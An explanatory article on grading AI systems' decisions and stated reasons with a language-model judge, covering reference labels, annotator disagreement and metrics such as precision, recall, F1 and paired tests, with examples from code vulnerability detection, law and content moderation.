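# Grading AI decisions and their stated reasons with a language-model judge

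## How a language model grades a decision and its reasons

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system, called the evaluated model. Researchers also call the judge an autograder or an LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The evaluated model often returns a decision, such as that a piece of code is vulnerable or a post breaks a rule, along with its stated reasons. Those reasons may not be what produced the decision inside the model, but people still act on them. For example, a programmer repairs the line that a security report names, so a report that correctly flags the code as vulnerable but names the wrong line is of little use.

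Experts can check such explanations, and they do when there are only a few dozen cases. But comparing ten models on a few hundred cases produces thousands of explanations, so a second model often checks them instead.

### One case from start to finish

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, print part of a real C function, `get_conn_text`, which is the input, next to a report that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about it. The function sets aside a fixed-size block of memory, called a buffer, for the text of a network address. It copies text into the buffer with the standard call `strncpy` and, further down, writes a formatted string with another standard call, `sprintf`.

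The real bug is in the `strncpy` call in the branch for `AF_UNIX` addresses, which are for connections between programs on the same machine. The call can read past the end of the data it copies (an out-of-bounds read). `strncpy` stops reading at a zero byte or a length limit, so if the source text has no zero byte and is shorter than the limit, it keeps reading into the memory that follows.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "yes", the function is vulnerable, but its stated reasons were wrong. The report attributes the vulnerability to the final `sprintf` writing without a bounds check, and describes the `strncpy` call as "good practice" that partially protects against overflow. A hurried reader might well believe this, because `sprintf` has no length limit of its own and has often caused problems elsewhere. Lu and colleagues note that a developer who followed the report would probably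 fix `sprintf` and leave the real bug untouched.

Grading this output requires a reference label and reference reasons. The reference label is the decision that counts as correct for the case, here "vulnerable". The reference reasons are the grounds that count as correct for that label, here the over-long read by `strncpy`. Lu and colleagues took both from the software's history for their test set. They labelled the code before a known security fix "vulnerable" and the code after it "patched". The reference reasons are written as a short root-cause statement linking the condition that triggers the fault to the operation where it occurs. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted these statements from public vulnerability records, code changes and developers' discussions, and human experts verified every one that entered the test set.

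Then comes the judge, again GPT-5. The evaluated models have to answer in a fixed structure, with a yes-or-no verdict in one field and a root cause in another. The judge compares the model's root cause with the reference root cause and returns MATCH or MISMATCH. Different wording does no harm, nor does a different route to the same cause, and the judge does not check every intermediate step. An explanation fails if it

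- attributes the fault to a different cause,
- points to the wrong variable, function, path or check,
- leaves out an essential causal link, or
- stays so general that nothing ties it to the code.

The `sprintf` explanation is a MISMATCH under that rule because it names the wrong function and describes an unsafe write, when the fault is an unsafe read.

What remains is to turn single verdicts into a score. Lu and colleagues treat the task as producing a pair, a verdict and its reasoning, and count a success on vulnerable code only when both halves are right. Each case receives one outcome:

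| Reference label | Model's decision | Judge's verdict on the reasons | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | MATCH | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | MISMATCH | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not used | False negative |
| Patched | Not vulnerable | Not used | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | MISMATCH | False positive |
| Patched | Vulnerable | MATCH | True negative |

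The `sprintf` report belongs in the second row, where a correct "yes" counts as a miss. The last row is more debatable. It covers cases where the model raises an alarm about code that developers have already repaired, but its reasons either omit the repaired fault or describe it as repaired. Lu and colleagues do not count such an answer as a false alarm about the fault under test, arguing that it can reflect a good understanding of the code. That is generous, because the user still receives an alarm.

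Adding up the rows gives the aggregate scores, including precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and recall (the share of faults the model found). Lu and colleagues compute each score twice, once from the decisions alone and once from the table above. On decisions alone, the `sprintf` report counts as a success. Reports of this kind were common in their study.

### The model against the reference, the judge against people

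Papers use the word "accuracy" both for how often the evaluated model is right about the code and for how often the judge is right about the evaluated model's answer. Readers can't infer one from the other. For example, a model's score of 90% doesn't show how often the judge was right.

Some notation from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, keeps them apart. Take *n* responses from the evaluated model. For each response let *z* be 1 if people would mark it correct and 0 if they would not, and let *ẑ* be 1 or 0 according to the judge. The quantity of interest is the true accuracy *θ*, the probability that *z* equals 1. What an evaluation usually prints is the share of responses that the judge passed:

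*p̂* = (*ẑ*₁ + *ẑ*₂ + … + *ẑ*ₙ) / *n*

The reported score is calculated without *z*. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct, which produces *p̂* = 1 whatever the true accuracy is. To find out how *ẑ* relates to *z*, someone has to collect a calibration set, which is a set of cases graded by both people and the judge, and compare the two sets of grades.

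Lu and colleagues compared 4,560 model outputs with references, covering ten models, two ways of prompting them and 228 pieces of code. They then compared the judge with human coders, who read 400 of those outputs for themselves, half with a MATCH verdict and half with a MISMATCH verdict. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) deals only with this checking of the judge, which has its own statistics and pitfalls. An evaluation that skips this step can still produce a precise-looking score, but nobody can tell how much of the score reflects the model and how much reflects the judge.

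### Why the reasons need a reader

A decision in a fixed format needs no language-model judge. If the model must answer "yes" or "no", one line of code can compare its answer with the reference label the same way every time. An answer that breaks the format may cause errors in the comparison, but that is a data-cleaning problem.

Free-text explanations can't be graded reliably by matching words. The explanations "the copy in the local-socket branch can run past the end of the path" and "`strncpy` over-reads its source when the terminator is missing" share hardly a word but could describe the same fault. Replacing `strncpy` with `sprintf` in the second keeps nearly every word but makes the explanation wrong. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. If the original second explanation were the reference, they would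 tend to score the altered version above the first explanation. Grading them correctly requires interpreting what they mean, and most current evaluations use a language-model judge for this.

The judge's mistakes therefore enter mainly through the reasons. In the outcome table, the judge's verdict changes the outcome only in the rows where the model answered "vulnerable". A model that answered "not vulnerable" to everything would score poorly, but judge errors could not affect its score. The more often a model answers "vulnerable", the more its reasoning score depends on the judge, while its decision score remains unaffected.

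Some set-ups also have the judge grade the decision, because ordinary code may fail to find the final answer when a model responds in running prose. Under the judge prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is written for this situation, the judge must pass a response if its final answer means the same as the reference, "disregarding any intermediate reasoning or explanation". Such a judge would pass the `sprintf` report. So knowing that a language model graded the answers isn't enough to tell whether anything graded the reasons.

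### With a reference, without one, or in pairs

The practice took its present form in 2023. Until then, most benchmarks used questions with short answers that a program could check, but chat assistants had begun to write long, open-ended ones. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues called grading with a language model "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), after trying it in a blog post earlier that year. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pick the better reply, and compared its choices with the human votes.

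In the same year, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a judge for summaries and dialogue. The prompt describes the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge first writes its own evaluation steps and then fills in a form with a score. Because the judge tended to return the same whole number, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge gives it. If the judge gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

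G-EVAL needs no reference answer, and much grading is still done without one. In the reference-free prompt printed in *VerifyBench* (2025), the judge receives a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, and has to work out whether the solution is correct. For `get_conn_text`, the judge would have to find the fault on its own. If it wrongly suspected `sprintf`, as the evaluated model did, it would give the report a good score.

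With a reference answer, the judge can compare answers instead of solving the problem itself. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the standard protocol as *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*), where *q* is the question, *r* the reference answer, *c* the candidate answer and *v* the judge's verdict. To grade a decision with reasons, *r* must also contain reference reasons, so that the judge can compare the explanation with them. Zheng and colleagues describe a "reference-guided" method for mathematics in which the judge first answers the question on its own and then receives that answer in the prompt as the reference. This may well help the judge, but no person has confirmed that the reference is correct, so the score is closer to one given without a reference.

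In pairwise preference, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 12 models make 66 pairs. Scoring each answer alone takes fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores are likely to drift when the judge model is replaced. A pairwise judge can work with or without a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes one prompt with no reference and another in which the judge must pick the output more similar to the reference.

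A preference between two reports doesn't show whether the decision and reasons in either one are correct. If both reports wrongly blame `sprintf`, the judge can still reasonably prefer the clearer one. To measure how often a model finds the right fault for the right reason, the judge has to grade each report separately against a reference.

### Law and moderation

Code security suits this kind of grading because a repair usually leaves evidence of what was broken, and law suits it because examiners have long marked the reasoning along with the result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on German law in two formats. The first has 531 short questions with yes-or-no labels, which are used to measure accuracy, while a judge scores the accompanying reasoning on a four-part scale. The second has 596 longer exam cases, for which the judge receives the task, a reference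 solution and the candidate's solution. It awards up to 100 points over ten criteria, with only 20 points for the correct result. Because the judge grades the result as well as the reasoning in the exam cases, its errors can affect the grade for the decision too. The paper's error analysis describes rare answers that reach the right decision but misapply the statute to the facts, a fault that the reasoning scores can capture and yes-or-no accuracy cannot.

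Research on content moderation has gone less far in grading reasons. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models label posts from the social network Bluesky and scored the labels against those of human annotators. For some posts, they also asked the models for a short justification and the policy passages that supported it, then used these to see whether models that disagree on a post also cite different rules. They did not compare the justifications with human-written reasons, so the study measures the accuracy of the decisions but not of the justifications.

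Writing such a standard is hard, even for people who do it professionally. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces human examiners' comments on one answer from a Thai bar exam. One examiner found the direction of the answer acceptable but gave it a 1 because the candidate had left out the decisive provision, Section 1023/1. Another considered the provision implicit in the answer and gave it a 7.

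## Reference labels and reference reasons

The two Thai examiners disagreed about the same answer, so a judge could not have agreed with both. Whoever builds a reference has to settle such disagreements before grading starts. They have to choose one label from a short list for the decision, and write down the right reasons in enough detail that a judge can recognise them in someone else's words.

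### Where references come from

A common way to set a label is to ask several people and take the majority answer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 225 pairs of sentences. Five people said whether the first sentence of each pair makes the second one true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). All five agreed on 105 pairs, four agreed on 68, and three agreed on 48. The other 4 pairs had no majority. All the pairs came from the "neutral" part of an older dataset, so these proportions may not be typical.

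A majority can also depend on which annotators vote. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an item that appears in two datasets. In the item, an author starts with "a set of hunches" about what goes wrong in agency management, and annotators had to say whether it follows that the hunches were unrealistic. Three of the four annotators compared from one dataset chose contradiction, while three of the four from the other chose neutral.

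Adjudication adds discussion and, if that fails, a ruling by another person. For the Bluesky study, two of the authors first labelled 100 posts and used their disagreements to write a codebook. They then labelled all 4,000 posts independently and disagreed on 314. They resolved 21 of these through discussion, and a third annotator decided the other 293. Majumdar and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 for this labelling (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the disagreements were over rude, intolerant or threatening posts. None of the annotators was a professional moderator, so the labels reflect one research team's reading of Bluesky's policy.

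Other references rest on documents, such as a security fix or a court judgment. Even if the document is reliable, the label can be wrong because the people who built the dataset misread it. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports that an older training set of European Court of Human Rights cases listed 3,549 as "no violation", but only 652 of them were cases in which the Court had found no violation. The Court had declared 2,612 of the others inadmissible, so it never examined whether a violation took place. The Court's own database has gaps too. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023) sampled 50 cases and found that the database's list of articles invoked by the applicant was incomplete in about a quarter of them.

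Reference reasons take longer to write than labels, so researchers often let a model draft them. In the vulnerability study, GPT-5 drafted root causes for 5,078 vulnerabilities and flagged 94 where the evidence conflicted. Two authors reviewed those 94 independently (kappa 0.76), and a third broke ties. They could settle only 14 and dropped the other 80. Two authors also wrote root causes for 100 unflagged vulnerabilities without seeing the drafts, and Lu and colleagues report that these agreed with GPT-5's every time. Finding no errors in 100 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 150 of the 4,984 unflagged drafts. The test set's 114 human-checked cases avoid this problem.

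### How RuleSafe-VL finds its disputed cases

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models to label moderation cases provisionally, then used the models' disagreements to direct expert review. The benchmark has 2,166 posts that combine an image with text. Experts broke the published policies of several platforms into 93 small conditions, called atomic rules. The reference reason for each post is a list of the rules it meets, rather than free text.

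OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 each labelled every case twice, which gave four provisional answers. If the four answers didn't all match, the case went to an expert. The expert first noted what was visible in the image and text, then checked which rules applied, and only then derived an outcome. The expert did not have to follow the models' majority answer.

Experts reviewed 1,161 cases in this way. They kept the majority answer in 651 and changed the answer or settled a tie in 440. They also removed 86 cases because they could find no stable reading, for instance when the policy allowed two incompatible interpretations or a decision would have required the user's history.

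The weak point is the cases where all four answers agreed, because two runs of the same model are likely to repeat a mistake and different models can share one. Lu, Wang and colleagues therefore had experts audit a random sample of 300 of these cases. Such an audit can reveal a common error, but it can't correct individual labels outside the sample.

### Why reasons are harder to fix than decisions

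People who agree on a label often give different reasons for it. Hong and colleagues sorted annotators' explanations into eight categories, such as "the text doesn't mention it" and "background knowledge suggests it". When all four annotators had chosen the same label for an item, two of their explanations fell into the same category 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. So if one annotator's reason served as the reference, another annotator's reason for the same label would fail to match even its category about a quarter of the time in the first dataset and over a third in the second.

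The categories are broad, so reasons within a category probably differ too. In the hunches example, two annotators chose contradiction based on background knowledge. One argued that people who write about a subject usually know something about it, and the other argued that the author had offered evidence. A judge comparing these two explanations could reasonably return MISMATCH.

Annotators also leave things out, and what they leave out depends partly on habit. Hong and colleagues compared four people who had labelled the same 115 items. One relied on inference from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. A reference written by either of them would favour models with the same habit. Two lawyers marked the relevant facts in European Court cases for Xu and colleagues, and one highlighted an average of 485 words for each article at issue, while the other highlighted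 373. A reason missing from a reference may be wrong, or the annotator may not have written it down, and the reference alone doesn't show which.

Reasons can also become outdated when the input changes, even if the label stays the same. Riedler and colleagues had the same five people judge each statement twice, first against a written caption and then against the photograph it described. For 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted, they compared all 850 pairs of explanations. In 234 pairs the person kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 the person kept the label but changed the reason. An evaluation that reuses reference reasons after changing the input could therefore mark sound explanations as wrong, even if every label is still correct.

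Some datasets have annotators highlight passages instead of writing free text. The highlights show where the evidence is, but not what the annotator inferred from it. *LiTEx* (2025), which introduced the eight categories, includes one example where the same highlights go with different explanations and another where different highlights go with the same explanation.

A reference reason also needs the right level of detail. If the reference for `get_conn_text` were only "a string function runs past the end of a buffer", the mistaken `sprintf` report would pass. If it included the exact number of bytes involved, many good explanations would fail. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) list twelve qualities of a good explanation, including completeness and conciseness, which conflict. They also found that correctness, completeness and plausibility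 were among the best predictors of which explanation people preferred. They define plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", so letting people pick their favourite from a set of model explanations is a risky way to obtain reference reasons.

### How far people agree

A second test of agreement in the Bluesky study was much less reassuring. Majumdar and colleagues took posts that two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, had labeled differently. Two authors independently judged which model had made the better decision and which had cited better policy support for its decision. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Kappa between the two authors was 0.27 for the decisions and 0.25 for the policy support. One post insulted Christ in crude sexual terms. Gemma labeled it intolerant and Qwen labeled it rude. One author accepted both models' decisions and both sets of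 citations, while the other preferred Gemma on both counts.

These figures are far below the 0.813 for the original labels, but they come from posts on which two models had already disagreed, and the authors were answering a different question. The two kappas are almost equal, so they don't show that reasons are harder to agree on than decisions. On posts that one model called rude and the other called safe, the authors agreed on the better policy support in 60% of cases and on the better decision in 40%.

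Xu and colleagues provide better evidence on reasons. They asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcome of European Court cases and highlight the facts that supported their prediction. Across 76 case-article pairs, kappa for the highlighted words averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Word-by-word comparison counts two lawyers as disagreeing when they rely on the same event but mark different sentences about it. Much of the disagreement also came from missing information, since the lawyers didn't know which part of Article 6, on fair trials, the applicant had invoked. But better instructions wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because the Convention is abstract enough for several lines of argument to justify the same outcome.

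Namazov and colleagues studied a different disagreement, between lawyers and software. They trained a classifier to predict violations and used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages that had driven its predictions. One lawyer, Expert A, also picked out passages from ten cases. A second lawyer, Expert B, then read the three sets of passages for each case, 30 documents in all, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. Expert B found the ISR passages neither supportive nor sufficient in nine of the ten cases, and the MaRC passages neither in seven. Many were broken fragments such as "000.8. on 28".

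The lawyers did not always agree with each other either. During training, four of them judged individual passages from five other cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but works for more than two raters), was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's.

Namazov and colleagues also had three language models judge the same 30 documents and compared their judgments with Expert B's. Kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.40 on sufficiency and from −0.23 to 0.29 on support, depending on the model and the prompt. Only 2 of the 18 confidence intervals lay entirely above zero. The judges were open-weight models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The design would also be a problem for a stronger judge, because with one expert and 30 documents, nobody can tell a poor judge from one that agrees with a different, equally competent lawyer.

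### Two experts, three reasons

Suppose a civil claim took eleven years, the appeal court refused to hold a hearing, and one of its judges had advised the claimant's opponent. Two lawyers conclude that the state violated Article 6, one citing the delay and the other the lack of a hearing. The evaluated model also answers "violation", but cites the judge's earlier work for the opponent. Assume each ground is sound and sufficient on its own.

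If the reference contains only the first lawyer's reason, the model's explanation is a MISMATCH because it names a different cause. It is still a MISMATCH if the second lawyer's reason is added. The judge has followed its instructions correctly in both cases, and the error comes from the incomplete reference.

If a case has *k* sound reasons, the reference lists *m* of them, and a model is equally likely to give any one of the *k*, the model's expected reason match is *m*/*k*. In this example, such a model would score 1/3 against the first lawyer's reference and 2/3 against both lawyers' references combined, even if it were always right. A model that always cites delay would score 100% against the first lawyer's reference, even if it were no better at law.

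The remedy is to send unmatched explanations to a lawyer, add the sound ones to the reference, and grade every model again with the longer list. Without regrading, models tested earlier would be graded more strictly than later ones.

Comparing a model's reason with a documented one shows whether the two match, but not whether the model's reason is sound. If the Court based its judgment on the delay and the model gives a different ground, that ground may still be legally sound. Similarly, a security fix documents one fault in a function, which may contain another that nobody has reported.

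### When people disagree, is a single reference worth having?

If competent people give different answers to the same case, a score against one of those answers measures agreement with the person who wrote it. People can also disagree while feeling confident. On pairs that split three to two, the annotators of Riedler and colleagues rated their confidence at 4.67 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.39 on unanimous pairs. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) adds that many items may have no single correct rating, and that checking judges against one anyway can lead evaluators to choose a judge that performs up to 34% worse than another they could have chosen.

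This objection to references is serious for rudeness but weaker for software faults. The over-long read in `get_conn_text` exists whether or not two programmers agree about it. Low agreement can also come from poor instructions or missing facts, as it partly did for the European Court lawyers. Those problems are worth fixing first, and there are three main options for the disagreement that remains.

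**Keeping several accepted reasons** suits the Article 6 case, where the reasons differ but don't conflict. Each addition takes expert time, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete. A longer list also makes accidental matches more likely, and a model could exploit it by naming every ground it can think of. The evaluation then needs a rule for answers that mix right and wrong reasons.

**The reference can keep the distribution of labels.** If three people out of five would remove a post, the reference is 0.6 for "remove" and 0.4 for "allow". A model that gives "remove" a probability of 0.9 is then off by 0.3. The main drawback is that this takes many annotators. With five people, the standard error of a share near 0.6 is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 0.22, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 100 people. Careless votes also count as much as considered ones. Counting free-text reasons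 requires sorting them into categories, which loses much of their content. The platform also still has to decide whether to remove the post or leave it up.

**Excluding disputed cases** is the simplest option, and it may remove few cases, as in the vulnerability study, which lost 80 out of 5,078. But a strict rule that kept only unanimous items would have left Riedler and colleagues with 105 of their 225 pairs. Dropping every disputed Bluesky post would mainly remove rude, intolerant and threatening content, which Bluesky leaves to human moderators, so the score would describe the easier part of the job. Exclusion also makes human agreement look higher. Two experts who tested themselves on part of RuleSafe-VL averaged 91.2 out of 100 (macro-F1) at identifying which rules a post meets, but the cases without a stable reading had already been removed.

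RuleSafe-VL keeps one kind of unclear case by making "underdetermined" a correct answer. Of its 2,166 cases, 1,248 have no final outcome until the model is told who the audience is or why someone posted the content. A picture of an injury may break the rules as shock material but not as medical education. Lu, Wang and colleagues also had to label outcomes for these added contexts, which meant more work for the experts. The method helps only when a missing fact would settle the case, not when two reviewers know all the facts and still read the rule differently.

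## What accuracy, precision and recall say about decisions

Once every case has a reference label, scoring the decisions is a matter of counting. Suppose a moderation model checks 1,000 posts, 50 of which break a rule according to the reference labels. The model flags 60 posts, and 40 of those really do break a rule. That fixes the other counts:

| Reference label | Model flags | Model allows | Total |
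|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Breaks no rule | 20 false positives (FP) | 930 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

A true positive here needs only the right decision, unlike in the vulnerability study, where the reasons also had to match. The usual scores are all ratios of these four counts:

| Score | Formula | In the example | What it measures |
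|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 970/1,000 = 97% | How often the decision is right |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/60 = 67% | How often a flag is right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 40/50 = 80% | What share of violations the model finds |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20/950 = 2.1% | What share of harmless posts the model flags |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 80/110 = 73% | Precision and recall combined |

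If 5% of posts break the rules, a program that allows every post is 95% accurate, so a model with 97% accuracy is only two percentage points better. When violations are rarer, allowing everything can be more accurate than using a model that catches most of them. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 test cases, 100 of them positive. A model that finds 80 of the positives and raises 495 false alarms is 94.9% accurate, while a rule that never flags anything is 99.0% accurate.

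Something similar happens with real models. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether models could tell if online comments were written with harmful intent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time but found only 25% of the harmful comments, a failure that the accuracy figure alone would not have shown. The exact figures are uncertain because the reference labels came from a formula applied to another model's ratings.

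Precision doesn't count the posts a model wrongly leaves unflagged, and recall doesn't count the posts it wrongly flags. A model that flagged a single post, correctly, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%, while one that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. Both would have a low F1, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two.

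F1, however, leaves out true negatives, and its value depends on which class counts as positive. Baygin and colleagues happen to use the same four counts as the example above. For these counts, F1 is 0.727 when violations are the positive class and 0.984 when harmless posts are.

### The same model on a different mix

If 500 of the 1,000 test posts broke a rule instead, and the model still found 80% of the violations and flagged 2.1% of the harmless posts, it would catch 400 violations and raise about 10.5 false alarms on average. Its precision would be 400/410.5, or 97%.

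| | 50 violations in 1,000 | 500 violations in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Precision | 67% | 97% |
| F1 | 73% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 89% |

Precision has risen by 30 points and accuracy has fallen by 8, although the model behaves exactly as before. There are simply fewer harmless posts to flag by mistake. If *π* is the share of violations in the test set, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

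precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Precision can fall sharply as positive cases become rarer, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same. With recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, Baygin and colleagues show precision falling from 88.9% when half the cases are positive to 0.8% when one in a thousand is. Precision can be low even when the false positive rate is very low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how often users see forbidden content. If 0.1% of the content breaks a policy and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong.

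*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measures the effect in financial data. Its detector scans the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves, which should mark official announcements such as new inflation figures. Precision was 100% on a calendar where every date had an announcement, and 91% on first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had one. On a third set of dates, only a tenth of which had an announcement, precision was 18%. The formula predicts 17.7% when given the share of dates with announcements, whereas averaging the first two results would predict about 95%.

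The first calendar could not have revealed the problem, because every candidate in it was real and the detector had no chance to raise a false alarm. For the same reason, a moderation test set made up almost entirely of violations reveals very little about how the model treats harmless posts.

So readers can't compare precision, accuracy or F1 across test sets with different mixes of harmful and harmless posts. Recall and the false positive rate are safer to compare, and a reader can use them together to work out the precision for any mix. Another option is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless posts that the model allows. It is 89% on both test sets above, and 50% for a program that allows everything. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between judges.

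These scores apply to a new set of cases only if those cases are equally hard, which is a strong assumption. The futures detector found 90% of the announcements on the first calendar but only about two-thirds on the other two. A model's recall would probably also change on a moderation test set with more rude posts and fewer obvious scams.

### Paired tests

A model can also score well by flagging almost everything, particularly on a balanced test set. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced a test for code that exposes this. They paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version. The model sees one function at a time and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the repaired one. For *N* pairs,

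pair accuracy = (pairs with both decisions right) / *N*

A model that flags every item in a set of 435 pairs has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%, but its pair accuracy is 0%.

An F1 of 67% would beat many real detectors. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the same 435 pairs. The system with the highest F1, 63%, wrongly flags 80% of the repaired functions and gets 22 pairs right. Ceka and colleagues' own system has an F1 of 49% but gets 103 pairs right.

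*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) reports the same pattern across seven models and six sets of pairs. Models that flagged both functions more often tended to have a higher F1 (rank correlation 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings), but F1 had almost no relation to pair accuracy (0.16). On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, but it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and got 11% of pairs right.

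Guessing can earn some credit on a paired test. A model that flags each function with probability *p*, regardless of the code, has a *p*(1 − *p*) chance of getting a pair right by flagging the vulnerable function and clearing the repaired one. At *p* = 0.5 that is 25%, which is higher than the scores of 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. But such a model is equally likely to get both functions wrong, so subtracting those reversed pairs from the correct ones gives guessing an expected score of zero.

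This correction can change the ranking. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, got 20.7% of pairs right and reversed 11.2%, for a net score of 9.5 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got fewer right, 17.7%, but reversed only 1.9%, for a net score of 15.8. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These low scores don't prove that the models understood nothing about the code. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on the same pairs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The pairs also contain an accidental clue, because the repaired function is longer in 87.5% of them, so a program that saw both versions side by side could do well by comparing lengths. The precision figure from a paired test doesn't apply to a real codebase, because half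 the functions in the test are vulnerable and few in a real codebase are.

In content moderation, a test can change the rule, since there is no repaired version of a post to compare. Zhang and colleagues have a model judge the same post under two different rules. In their example, a model gives each of three posts the same answer under both rules. It is right about two of the three posts under each rule, which looks passable, but it judges only one post correctly under both.

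### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy gives a missed violation and a false alarm the same weight, though the two are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a stricter model than the one in the first example flags 150 posts, 48 of them correctly. It misses only 2 violations but raises 102 false alarms. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with 97% for the first model, and its F1 is 48%, compared with 73%.

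If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, however, the first model does 10 × 20 + 20 = 220 units of harm and the stricter one does 2 × 20 + 102 = 142. The stricter model is the better choice whenever a miss does more harm than about ten false alarms. Baygin and colleagues tried five cut-off points for one classifier, also with a ratio of 20 to 1, and the cut-off chosen for the best F1 led to the most harm.

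In code security, false positives are often the greater concern, because analysts already receive more alerts than they can check. Ding and colleagues therefore suggest setting a ceiling on the false positive rate, such as 0.5%, and reporting the share of vulnerabilities that the detector misses under that ceiling. This requires a detector that gives each function a score, so that the evaluator can move the cut-off. If a language model answers only "yes" or "no", the evaluator can change its false positive rate only by changing the prompt or the model.

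Weighing the harm of a false positive against that of a false negative takes a judgment that can't be derived from the four counts. But if an evaluation publishes all four, readers can apply their own weighting.

### Cases without a decision

When a model can answer "can't tell", its accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats those answers. Rao and Callison-Burch work through a table of 100 cases in which both the person and the model could answer "can't tell". Dropping every case where either one did so leaves 70 cases and an accuracy of 71.4%. Counting "can't tell" as a "no" gives 70.0%, and treating it as a third answer gives 60.0%.

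If the evaluator drops cases that the model leaves undecided, a model can raise its accuracy by declining the hard ones. The evaluator therefore also needs to report coverage, the share of cases that the model decided. Dropping undecided cases makes more sense if a person will review them anyway. If the platform leaves undecided posts online, counting them as "allow" is closer to what users experience.

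A verdict can also be missing by accident. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited answers to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.2 reached the limit before giving a verdict in 19.3% of its answers. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, this never happened. Ceka and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error, while Cichoń and Dmitruk record it as a separate outcome.

### Wrong reference labels

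All of these scores assume that the reference labels are right. Suppose 5% of them are wrong, and a perfect model judges the 1,000 posts. It disagrees with the 50 wrong labels, so its measured accuracy is 95%. More generally, if a model's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

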